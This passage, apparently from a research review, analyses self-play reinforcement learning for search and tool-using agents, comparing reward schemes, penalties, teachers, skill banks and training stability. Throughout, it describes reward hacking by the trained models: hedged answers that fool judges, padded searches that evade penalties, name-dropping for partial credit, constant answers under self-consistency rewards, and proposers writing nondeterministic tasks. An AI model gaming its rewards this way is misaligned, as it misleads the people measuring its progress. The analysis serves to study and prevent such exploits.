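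Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original kept near copies below 0.5% from the 60th round on. With this correction, the method needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as training with a difficulty reward did in 150 rounds. Each method ran only once, and the final totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, which removed the simplest way to copy them.

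*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao et al., 2026) uses gradient alignment for agents that repair software. The reward for a generated repair task is the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient of a held-out set of trusted tasks, or zero if the task is invalid. After three rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, had risen from 42.6% to 50.4%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reward, because the main ablations don't remove it. The system also summarizes the agent's past failures to guide new tasks, and removing those summaries lowered the score by 4.2 points.

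Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the choice of trusted tasks. For search agents this would be a serious drawback, because self-generated questions are meant to replace a trusted set of questions and answers. A small trusted set might be feasible, but the proposer would then favour questions that resemble it. Both methods also rely on programs that check solutions, whereas a search agent would have to calculate the gradient from a recorded answer that might be wrong.

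### Predicting the pass rate with a probe

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROPEL, a three-stage method that keeps the pass rate as the target but avoids measuring it for every new question.

1. A model generates a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times. This happens only once.
2. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes a task. The probe learns to predict whether the solver's pass rate will fall in a target range, which for code and mathematics is one to three successes in eight attempts.
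3. Reinforcement learning trains the generator on the probe's score, with a fixed penalty for invalid tasks. The solver takes no part in this stage.

Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the generator can't raise its score by changing its own activations. It has to change the task.

Wolf and colleagues tested the results with real solver attempts instead of the probe's predictions. The share of coding tasks in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For software repair, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. Even after these increases, at least four in five tasks fell outside the range.

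Training against one fixed probe also made the generator concentrate on a single topic, presumably one that the probe scored highly. Wolf and colleagues reduced this by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores as the reward, so that a task had to score well on all of them. This kept most of the improvement, with 86% more tasks in the target range than before training.

The solver in a proposer-solver loop keeps changing, so a probe trained on past attempts would predict what was hard for an earlier version of the solver, and would need retraining on new attempts from time to time. It would also share the weakness of pass rate as a measure of difficulty. If "Temptations singer" has a pass rate of 20% in the training pool, an accurate probe will learn to score questions like it as suitably hard.

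## How the solver is rewarded, and how its search habits drift

An outcome reward gives the same score to a careful search, a lucky guess and a long wander through irrelevant pages if they all end in the same answer. It therefore reinforces lucky guesses on ambiguous questions such as "Temptations singer".

The solver can also answer correctly from memory without searching well. Tan and colleagues give it −0.5 if it answers without using any tool, but one irrelevant search avoids that penalty. They also filter out questions that need no tools, which helps, but the filter relies on a frozen verifier that can't detect answers the solver has memorized since the verifier was frozen.

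A rollout can also reach the right answer with unnecessary searches. Wu and colleagues, whose proposer starts from paths in Wikidata, give an example in which the solver had to find a magistrate's date of birth. Its second search returned his biography, including the date, but the solver searched for the date again before answering. An outcome reward does not penalize the extra search, and in training GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as the search that found the answer.

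### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter most on hard questions. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, about 5% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the solver is right 10% of the time, about 31% of them are wrong.

If the solver got a question wrong in all five attempts, the judge would accept at least one of them about 23% of the time. GRPO would usually give the accepted attempt an advantage of +2.00. SearchMaster makes eight attempts, which raises the chance to 34%. A single false acceptance can make an impossible question look hard but solvable, and lift its proposer's reward from 0.2 to as much as 1.

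Random grading mistakes mostly add noise, but consistent ones are worse because the solver can learn to trigger them. If a judge tends to accept "San Francisco, or possibly Boston" when the recorded answer is either city, hedging will earn more reward than choosing one. If it accepts "California" for "San Francisco", the solver can stop searching once it knows the state. If the solver produces such answers even occasionally, training will make them more common.

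Training can raise a solver's score from a judge while lowering its score from string comparison. To measure judged accuracy, Wu and colleagues first check for an exact match, then have DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the remaining answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with ordinary Search Self-play, its average judged accuracy rose from 52.3 to 54.2, but its exact-match score fell from 41.5 to 38.9. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, also fell.

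The choice of scorer can also change which method wins. The table shows TriviaQA scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base after two kinds of training.

| Training | Exact match | Judged accuracy | Accepted only by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | 59.8 | 72.8 | 13.0 |
| Wu and colleagues' full method | 52.8 | 75.6 | 22.8 |

The full method may have produced more correct answers in looser wording, as happened in *SanSi*. The judge may also have been too generous to that wording. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but a person could by reading a sample of the answers that only the judge accepted.

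Using a different judge for the final test gives some protection against mistaking reward hacking for improvement. Tan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model to reward the solver during training, and GPT-5 to evaluate it. If the solver had mainly learned to exploit the training judge, its BrowseComp-Plus score would probably not have doubled under GPT-5. A weakness that both judges share would still go unnoticed.

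### How opening documents becomes a habit

SearchMaster's solver has tools to search for documents, open one to read it, and find an exact phrase in a document it has opened. Early in training, the solver often gets the information it needs by opening documents, so the outcome reward reinforces opening them.

Suppose the solver attempts a question eight times. It opens documents in four attempts and gets three right. In the other four, it answers from the search results alone and gets one right. Half of the eight attempts are correct, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts that opened documents and −2 for the others, so training makes the solver more likely to open documents.

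Learning to open pages is useful, but the reward doesn't limit how many the solver opens. Later in training, a correct rollout may open ten pages when only three mattered, and GRPO reinforces all ten opens. If needless opens are equally common in correct and wrong rollouts, their advantages roughly cancel, so training doesn't discourage them.

Tan and colleagues found that the number of document opens per search rose steadily during training. In late solver rollouts with at least twice as many opens as searches, 56.3% of the extra opens were of documents the solver had already seen. The rest were of new documents, so some of the extra browsing may have been useful.

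### The over-opening penalty

To control the habit, Tan and colleagues subtract a penalty that depends on the ratio of opens to searches:

penalty = 0.5 × clip((opens/searches − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), 0, 1)

The clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. At a ratio of 2, the fraction is (2 − 1.5)/1 = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Opens per search | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
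|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or fewer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, so the solver never gains by giving up accuracy for tidier browsing. Using a ratio also lets the solver open many documents when a question requires them, as long as it keeps searching.

But the solver can also lower the ratio of opens to searches by searching more. With ten opens and five searches, the penalty is 0.25. Two more searches lower the ratio to about 1.43 and remove the penalty, even if the new queries are useless. If the queries are also distinct, they count towards the depth reward that SearchMaster gives its proposer. The penalty therefore gives the solver a reason to pad its searches when it opens too many documents, which the outcome reward alone did not. A penalty on reopened documents would target the waste more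 directly.

With the penalty, the ratio stayed low throughout training, but that alone doesn't show whether the solver opened less or searched more. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 57.71% to 60.24%, a gain of 21 questions out of 830. Given the benchmark's margin of error, this is modest evidence that the penalty improved the agent's accuracy as well as its search habits.

### Why both roles pick up the habit

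SearchMaster uses the same weights for the proposer and the solver but prompts them differently. Each update uses 1,024 rollouts, half from each role, and both roles call the same tools in the same format. Training that makes the solver more likely to open another document after a search therefore also changes the proposer's weights.

SearchMaster rejects questions if the proposer used its tools too little, so the proposer has a separate incentive to open documents. Without the penalty, the ratio rose in both roles. The habit may have spread through the shared weights, or the two roles may have learned it separately. A run with two separate models, as in Dr. Zero, would help distinguish these explanations.

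Penalizing only the solver would mean that half of the training rollouts could still reinforce the habit, so Tan and colleagues also apply the penalty to the proposer, for questions that earn the depth reward. If such a question would earn 0.92 but the proposer made two opens per search while writing it, the reward falls to 0.67.

### Partial credit for naming the right items

The penalty discourages one bad habit without showing the solver which searches were useful. Wu and colleagues try to do that with the Wikidata path behind each question. Every item on the path except the answer becomes a waypoint. If the solver's answer is wrong, the program looks for the waypoints' titles in the solver's reasoning and calculates coverage, the share that it finds. The reward is then

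- 1 for a correct answer, whatever the coverage
- 0.3 × (coverage / highest coverage in the group) for a wrong answer in a valid format

In one example, the question asks which organization preserves the papers of a naturalist who joined an early American river expedition. The path has four waypoints before the answer, the American Philosophical Society. The solver identified the expedition, its co-leader William Dunbar and the naturalist George Hunter, but answered "National Anthropological Archives". It had named three of the four waypoints, so its coverage was 0.75.

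Suppose all five attempts at this question are wrong, with coverages of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. An outcome reward would give the group no training signal. Partial credit gives rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.33, +0.50, +0.50, −1.17 and −1.17.

The small weight of 0.3 keeps a wrong answer's reward well below a correct one's in the same group, but when every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The best wrong attempt then gets an advantage of +1.33, more than the +1.22 that a correct attempt gets when two of five succeed. GRPO also reinforces every token in that wrong attempt, including "National Anthropological Archives".

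In the ablation with Qwen3-8B, partial credit raised the average score from 55.2 to 56.1. The gain is small but fairly consistent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 across repeated runs. Partial credit added only about 15% to the time per search turn.

The obvious shortcut is to mention names without using them. The program checks for exact strings in the reasoning, so a solver could copy every name from its search results and get credit for any that happened to be waypoints. In the path from Einstein to ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and Bern, one mention of "ETH Zurich" counts twice because it also contains "Zurich". Because the program divides by the highest coverage in the group, an attempt that names one waypoint gets the full 0.3 if no other attempt names more.

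Wu and colleagues' solver searched more, averaging 5.1 turns by the end of training compared with 3.5 under ordinary Search Self-play. The share of its reasoning that overlapped with retrieved text also rose, from 43.9% to 46.1%. They take this as a sign that the solver used its evidence better, though copying names would also increase the overlap. The correlation between coverage and correctness started near or below zero and rose only to 0.16. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may partly reflect how long or intensively the solver searched.

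### A teacher that has seen the proposer's searches

The proposer's own searches, like a path from a knowledge graph, record how a question came about. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this record to a third role, the teacher, which guides the solver.

1. The proposer searches and writes a question. The program keeps the searches along with the question and answer.
2. The solver sees only the question and writes a rollout.
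3. The teacher sees the question and the proposer's searches. It reads the solver's rollout and, at each token, calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the solver's probabilities towards the teacher's, while GRPO continues to reward correct answers.

Suppose the question is where the company that distributed "Revenge" is based, and the solver has just found that company's name. The solver gives a 60% chance to searching for the song again and 40% to searching for the company. The teacher, whose context includes the proposer's search for the company, gives 10% and 90%. If these are the only options, the KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Training lowers the divergence by making the search for the company more likely, whereas an outcome reward couldn't single out this choice.

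The teacher is the same size as the solver, and after each training step its weights move 5% of the way towards the solver's current weights. The teacher's advantage therefore comes from its extra information, not from greater ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested what that information has to include. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a teacher that saw only the recorded answer did not help. The average exact-match score was 37.7, compared with 37.9 without a teacher. Adding the number of hops gave 38.1. The proposer's search record helped more, with half of it giving 39.0 and the whole record 39.6.

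The teacher's influence also has to fade. The table shows average scores after each of three rounds of training.

| Weight on the teacher's guidance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| 0.1 throughout | 37.7 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 0.1, then 0.03 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 39.6 |

A constant weight of 0.1 gave the solver a good start, but it then barely improved, and by the third round it was no better than a solver with no teacher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance may introduce a modest bias. Strong guidance from the teacher could well become harmful once the solver has better strategies of its own.

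The teacher has information that the solver lacks, so it may favour a search for Empire Distribution before the solver has found any page that mentions it. By copying that choice, the solver could learn a shortcut, guessing the next name instead of looking it up. Zhang and colleagues' solver used fewer searches than Dr. Zero's, 1.9 per question against 2.4, and its queries were less repetitive. Its accuracy was also higher, so the gain in efficiency was probably real to some degree. But a solver that guessed intermediate steps would also search less. Checking whether the names in each query had appeared in the question or earlier results would help show whether the solver was guessing.

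The teacher can also pass on the proposer's unnecessary searches. In a published three-hop example, the proposer made three searches about the footballer Chris Charsley and asked which team he faced in his only match for England. One lookup can answer that question, and the second search had already revealed the opponent, Ireland, but the teacher would still take all three searches as the route to follow.

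### A bank of lessons from failed searches

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, keep the outcome reward but also store advice drawn from the solver's failures. Their system, SESA, stores this advice in a bank of written skills, each of which describes when it applies, what to avoid and how to phrase useful queries. The bank starts with 15 skills that people wrote and 142 from an earlier round of self-play.

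Before each attempt, the program retrieves the three skills most relevant to the question and adds them to the solver's prompt. The proposer never receives them. When the solver fails a question that it sometimes answers correctly, the program may save a record of the failure. Every ten steps, if at least 20 records have accumulated, DeepSeek-v4-pro writes new skills from up to 30 of them. The program leaves out near duplicates and later deletes skills that seem to do harm.

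With Qwen3-4B, the average score was 56.2 for the full system and 53.5 when the bank received no new skills from the solver's failures. Ordinary Search Self-play scored 53.9, so the bank was no help without those new skills. Most of the benefit ended up in the solver's weights, since the score was still 55.7 when Fu and colleagues switched the bank off for the final test. However, some of the improvement may come from DeepSeek-v4-pro's own knowledge rather than the solver's experience.

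Because the failure records include the recorded answer, a skill written from them might reveal that answer or teach a rule that fits the proposer's mistakes. If the solver keeps naming other members for "Temptations singer", the skill might advise it to choose a group's founder. The solver would then match "Otis Williams" more often, though the question would still be ambiguous. The program gives priority to repeated failures, which probably makes this more likely, since many of them are caused by ambiguous questions and wrong recorded answers.

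The scoring can also credit skills that didn't help. Each correct answer adds a point to all three retrieved skills, and each wrong answer subtracts one from each. The program deletes a skill if its total is negative after at least three retrievals, unless it is one of the original handwritten skills. Suppose a skill doubles the solver's success rate on a hard type of question from 20% to 40%. Over ten rollouts, it would typically score 4 − 6 = −2, and the program would delete it. A useless skill retrieved for easier questions, which the solver answers correctly 60% of the time, would typically score +2, and the program would keep it. Comparing attempts with and without each skill would measure its value more fairly, but would require more rollouts.

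### How much of the gain comes from one small benchmark

The ablations of partial credit, the teacher and the stored skills share a weakness. About half of the average gain in each comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much as any other benchmark.

| Addition | Model | Average gain, all seven benchmarks | Average gain without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for waypoints | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
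| Teacher that sees the proposer's searches | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Skills from failures | Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The Bamboogle gains are about 4, 7 and 11 questions. A single Bamboogle score has a standard error of about four points, or five questions, so chance could explain much of these differences. Without Bamboogle, all three gains remain positive but are smaller than the headline averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues also report their best training checkpoint, which tends to favour lucky results. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues use exact match while the other two teams use a judge.

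### Subtasks that a program can check

Partial credit is harder to game when a program can observe progress directly. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for simulated household tasks, science experiments and everyday apps. The proposer acts in the environment and marks each subtask it completes, and the program saves the environment's state at that point. If the solver doesn't finish the task, its reward is the share of those saved states that it reached. To earn credit for putting a mug in a cupboard, the solver has to move the mug there rather than just write "mug" and "cupboard".

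These rewards also provide a training signal when every attempt fails. Five failed attempts would always get the same reward under an outcome reward, but would do so only about 1% of the time here if each were equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks.

Under this formula, a solver that reaches every saved state but fails the final task gets a reward of 1, the same as for success, because partial credit is not capped below 1. The proposer also earns a bonus for each subtask it declares, so adding easy ones can raise its reward. Liu and colleagues remove a subtask as redundant only if it makes the same change as another and the two descriptions are similar.

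A search agent's task leaves no physical result to check, such as a mug that has been moved. The closest equivalent would be to check which documents the agent retrieved, but retrieving the right page doesn't show that the agent understood it or used it to choose the next search.

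## How the two roles are updated, and why training stalls or collapses

Once every rollout has a reward, the program updates both roles. The roles depend on each other, so a fault in one role's training soon affects the other.

### One shared model or two separate ones

Search Self-play and SearchMaster each train one model as both proposer and solver. In each step of Search Self-play, the model writes a batch of questions and attempts each valid one five times. Search Self-play then updates the same weights with GRPO on the solver's attempts and REINFORCE on the proposer's rollouts, so the updated model writes the next batch of questions.

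Dr. Zero trains a proposer and a solver in turn. In each round, Yue and colleagues first train the proposer for 50 steps while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes a set of questions, and the solver trains on them for 50 steps. These questions are matched to the solver's ability at the start of the round, so they can become too easy as the solver trains.

Sharing weights can hurt training a lot when the roles have little in common. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, such as one that books flights. The generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the solver has to produce that call from the request and the list. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks rose from 24.85 to 47.84 when the roles were separate models, but only to 30.42 when they shared one. Acikgoz and colleagues argue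 that the two roles' updates interfere because the generator has to explore while the solver has to be precise.

The two roles of a search agent have more in common than Tool-R0's do, and Search Self-play and SearchMaster both improved considerably with shared weights. Sharing weights is therefore unlikely to cause a loss as large as Tool-R0's, but determining whether it is better than separating them would require training the same search system both ways.

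### The cost of scoring a question

Training both the proposer and the solver with GRPO requires nested sampling, which means generating several questions from the same starting document and several solver attempts at each question. With m questions and n attempts at each, this takes m + mn rollouts. Yue and colleagues tested a version that uses 4 + 16 = 20 rollouts per document.

With eight questions per document and eight attempts at each, SearchMaster can require 72 rollouts. Tan and colleagues train the solver only on its attempts at the question with the highest reward, so at most 16 of the 72 enter the update. This choice also magnifies any flaw in the reward. If one of the eight questions looks deep only because it is ambiguous, the solver may be trained on that question.

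Dr. Zero's proposer writes one question per document and the solver attempts it five times, for a total of six rollouts. The program then has no other question from that document to compare it with. It could compare the question with the whole batch, but Yue and colleagues found that such a baseline became unstable when the batch mixed different kinds of question. Their alternative, hop-grouped relative policy optimization (HRPO), compares questions for which the program requested the same number of hops:

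advantage = (reward − mean of the hop group) / standard deviation of the hop group

In an invented example, one-hop questions earn 0.3 on average and four-hop questions earn 0.8, with equal numbers of each, so the batch average is 0.55. A fairly good one-hop question that earns 0.5 is below this average, and a mediocre four-hop question that earns 0.7 is above it. If rewards were compared with the batch average, training would make the first question less likely and the second more likely. Hop grouping reverses both effects because it compares each question only with others that have the same number of hops. This matters because the program, not the proposer, decides how many hops each question should have.

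The questions in a hop group still come from different documents, so a question about an obscure village may earn a higher reward than one about a capital city just because the search engine is worse at finding the village. GRPO avoids this by comparing questions from the same document. With hop grouping, such differences add noise, though each average covers more questions than in GRPO. With the default mix, a batch of 256 has about 102 one-hop questions and 26 four-hop ones.

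With the 3-billion-parameter model, HRPO scored 0.326 and GRPO 0.320. Each round of proposer training took 4.2 hours with HRPO and 10.6 hours with GRPO on the same eight GPUs. GRPO did better on multi-hop benchmarks, 0.239 against 0.220, and Yue and colleagues suggest that complex questions need GRPO's extra sampling. But nearly all of that difference comes from Bamboogle, where GRPO got 34 questions right and HRPO 25. On the other three multi-hop benchmarks, both averaged 0.227. HRPO therefore seems to have shortened training with little loss of accuracy.

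Lu and colleagues compared training algorithms for both roles using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 41.5 before training. A role produces five rollouts at a time when trained with GRPO and a single rollout when trained with REINFORCE.

| Proposer | Solver | Average score | Generation time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | REINFORCE | 42.0 | 9.1 s |
| GRPO | REINFORCE | 46.5 | 50.1 s |
| REINFORCE | GRPO | 49.5 | 83.4 s |
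| GRPO | GRPO | 50.9 | 504.4 s |

Using GRPO for both roles took six times as long as the default in the third row and added 1.4 points. Each average has a standard error of about one point, so that gain is uncertain.

Lu and colleagues conclude that GRPO is more useful for the solver than for the proposer. However, a REINFORCE solver makes one attempt per question, so the proposer's reward can only be 0 or 1. A question the solver answers correctly half the time then looks trivial or impossible at random. Some of the benefit of training the solver with GRPO may come from giving the proposer a better measure of difficulty.

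### Training only one role

Lu and colleagues also tested whether both roles need to learn, by updating one and keeping the other fixed.

| Roles trained | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Both | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

When only the solver trained, its reward soon levelled off near 0.9. At that average, at most about 41% of groups of five attempts should contain both correct and incorrect answers, so most of the rollouts gave the solver no training signal. Its scores on NQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA rose at first and then fell, which Lu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the fixed proposer's questions.

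When only the proposer was trained, single-hop accuracy rose by 9 points, even though the run gave no reward for answering questions. Lu and colleagues think the model learned to use the search tool better. But multi-hop accuracy fell by 6.5 points, and on Bamboogle the number of correct answers dropped from 64 to 40.

When both roles trained, the solver's reward rose and later dipped slightly. Lu and colleagues take the dip as a sign that the proposer had learned to write harder questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the questions as increasingly difficult. But the reward would also dip if more bad questions passed the checks, so the benchmark gains are better evidence that the curriculum worked.

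Tool-R0 benefited less than Search Self-play from training the proposer. With its generator frozen, Tool-R0's average score still rose to 41.65, about three-quarters of the gain from training both roles, whereas training only the solver in Search Self-play achieved about a third. Tool-R0 filters its tasks and sorts them from easy to hard before training the solver, which may partly make up for a generator that doesn't adapt.

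### Reusing old questions

At the start of Search Self-play training, almost none of the proposer's questions pass the checks, so the program has to fill each batch with something else. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Lu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

| How the program fills the batch | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.3 |
| Dummy questions that teach nothing | 41.4 |
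| New questions until the batch is full | 42.4 |
| Valid questions from any earlier step | 44.4 |
| Valid earlier questions, with the store emptied every 10 steps | 48.7 |

Writing new questions until the batch is full is slow. If 5% pass, filling a batch of 256 takes about 5,120 proposals. This method also scored lower than reusing questions, probably because the solver learns more from a question by practising on it several times.

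Without a limit on reuse, the solver overfits to old questions, and as it masters them, the proposer earns less and less for having written them. Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in self-play generally, and propose periodically checking stored tasks and removing those the model answers with little uncertainty. Emptying the store every 10 steps is cruder, but it raised the score by 4.3 points, a clear gain even with a standard error of about one point. Lu and colleagues used this setting for their main results.

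### How a small penalty stopped the proposer

In standard Search Self-play, a rejected question earns a reward of 0. When Lu and colleagues changed this to −0.1, the share of valid questions fell towards zero and training broke down.

Lu and colleagues' version of REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, so a reward of 0 for a rejected question has no effect. A reward of −0.1 for a rejected question makes everything the model wrote in that rollout less likely, and the probability moves to other outputs, most of which are also invalid. If 5 of 100 questions are valid and earn 0.5 each, the positive rewards add up to 2.5 and the penalties for the other 95 add up to −9.5.

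Lu and colleagues saw the proposer's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rise steadily. This led to more invalid questions and so more penalties, and the proposer's average reward fell towards −0.1, the average it would get by failing every time.

Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose. This experiment kept every old question in the store, so as new ones stopped arriving, the solver kept practising on the same pool. Judged by the solver's reward alone, training would have seemed to be going well.

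This collapse was instability rather than reward hacking, because the proposer's reward fell along with the quality of its questions.

Negative rewards don't always destabilize self-play, though Lu and colleagues warn that punitive rewards can. SearchMaster's proposer can receive a reward of −0.5 and still trains successfully, but it uses GRPO, which compares each question's reward with those of other questions from the same document. The risk in Search Self-play probably came from penalizing questions without a baseline when almost all of them failed.

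### What happens without a data gate

A data gate is a filter that controls which generated tasks enter training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) tested whether stability depends more on the gate or on the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on two tasks.

The first is the deduction task from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. The gate checks that the program runs and gives the same output twice. The second task uses an invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, x)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. Every valid expression has exactly one output, and the model did not see the language in its original training.

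Each role can have a grounded or an intrinsic reward. A grounded solver earns a reward for matching the interpreter's output. An intrinsic solver never sees that output, and its reward is proportional to how many of its 16 attempts give the same answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which is calculated from the interpreter's output if the proposer is grounded and from the output the proposer claimed if it is intrinsic.

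The table gives accuracy after training. Before training it was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
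| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three runs with the gate learned and all four without it collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The conclusion about rewards holds only for Python, since grounded solvers in the invented language stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the language's interpreter, which never gives an ambiguous output and so partly replaces the gate. The gains with the gate are also less certain in the invented language, because a test of 150 questions has a standard error of about four points.

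The solvers collapsed in two ways. An intrinsic solver can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. Suppose it answers 0 in nine of its 16 attempts and gives seven different answers in the rest. Each 0 earns 9/16 and each other answer earns 1/16, so training makes 0 more likely. Once all 16 attempts answer 0, they all earn 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the solver to change. The reward hacking was clear on Python, where the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, meaning it earned nearly full reward with almost no correct answers.

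Grounded solvers collapsed because of the tasks the proposer wrote. Without the gate, it wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, for example because Python uses random numbers when it stores some kinds of data. As with "Temptations singer", the recorded answer was then only one of several possible ones, and the solver needed luck to match it. Such programs lower the solver's pass rate and so raise the proposer's reward, which means the proposer's behaviour fits the definition of reward hacking.

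### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python experiments with an intrinsic solver and no gate, Pu and colleagues found that training collapsed faster with a grounded proposer, whose reward depends on true outputs, than with an intrinsic one, although both runs ended near zero. One would expect grounding to make training safer, and they call this result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more quickly, even when they converge on a wrong answer.

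The evidence for the paradox is thin. It rests mainly on the speed of two Python runs, and in the invented language the run with the grounded proposer ended up much less damaged, at 0.38 against 0.18. The explanation also conflicts with another claim by Pu and colleagues, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Still, the finding shows that improving the proposer's reward won't reliably rescue a solver whose reward doesn't depend on the truth.

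### A gate that leaks

With both roles on intrinsic rewards, Pu and colleagues then changed the Python gate to admit a fixed share of failing programs, chosen at random, along with every valid one.

| Failing programs admitted | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The problem appeared in the training data much earlier than in the test scores. At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. A broader average over several kinds of test responded even more slowly. At a 40% leak, it was still slightly above its starting value, although the solver could no longer do its training task.

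As with the reading test, accepting even a small share of the bad proposals matters when most proposals are bad. If 90 of 100 programs are bad, accepting 5% of the bad ones makes 31% of the accepted programs bad, and accepting 40% of them makes it 78%.

The threshold is uncertain. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failing programs. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, this leak did a lot of damage when it started late and almost none when it was there from the beginning, possibly because individual runs vary widely.

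The solver also stalled eventually under a strict gate. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440. By then, less than 1% of the proposer's output was entering the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding outside tasks instead.

### How far the Python results apply to search

The closest thing to this gate among search agents is the reading test in Search Self-play. Training without it barely improved the solver, which supports the view that filtering matters, but the solver's performance didn't fall to near zero. Dr. Zero has no separate verifier and still improved.

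Differences in the rewards probably explain much of this. Pu and colleagues' proposer earns the full reward for a program whose output the solver never predicts correctly, whereas Dr. Zero's proposer earns no difficulty reward for a question the solver never answers correctly. Pu and colleagues' experiments vary where the correct answer comes from, but not how the reward depends on the pass rate. They also don't test Dr. Zero's arrangement, in which the solver is rewarded for matching an answer the proposer wrote. Their intrinsic solver is closer to R-Zero's, which learns from majority votes.

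Search is more dangerous in one respect, because a search proposer can learn its verifier's consistent weaknesses. Pu and colleagues' gate let failing programs through at random, so the proposer couldn't learn which ones would pass. The same average leak could therefore do more damage in search. No interpreter can check factual questions, so a search agent's gate will always leak to some extent.

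### How questions lose variety

A proposer that writes only valid questions can still write nearly the same one over and over. Yu and colleagues explain that a model drawing on its own most probable outputs tends to produce familiar, tidy tasks and few rare ones. Filters can make this worse, because if questions about birthplaces, for example, usually pass the checks, training will favour them. The difficulty reward corrects this only slowly because it scores each question separately, so the hundredth question about a birthplace earns as much as the first until the solver gets better at them.

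Most systems try to prevent this by varying what the proposer starts from. Lu and colleagues sorted their proposer's questions by topic and found that the mix stayed balanced throughout training. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the program picks the answers at random from a fixed set. The questions could also all be simple lookups even if their topics are balanced.

For each task, Tool-R0's program gives the generator a subject area, a number of tools and a number of calls. It then generates 10,000 candidates, removes near duplicates and invalid tasks, and keeps 2,000. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of written instructions for different kinds of task, and lets the proposer work without them part of the time so it can discover new kinds. In the paper's logic experiments, a proposer without this guidance produced no valid puzzles.

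A repetition penalty acts on the reward instead. The program groups similar questions in a batch and lowers each question's reward according to the size of its group. The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. A penalty based on wording would miss the overlap between "Where is the company that distributed 'Revenge' based?" and "In which city does the distributor of XXXTentacion's single have its headquarters?", which share few words but need the same searches. It would also punish "Where was Edwin Lutyens born?" and "Where was Gertrude Jekyll born?", even though they lead to different pages. A proposer could avoid such a penalty by rephrasing its questions. A penalty based on the documents that the solver needs would be harder to cheat.

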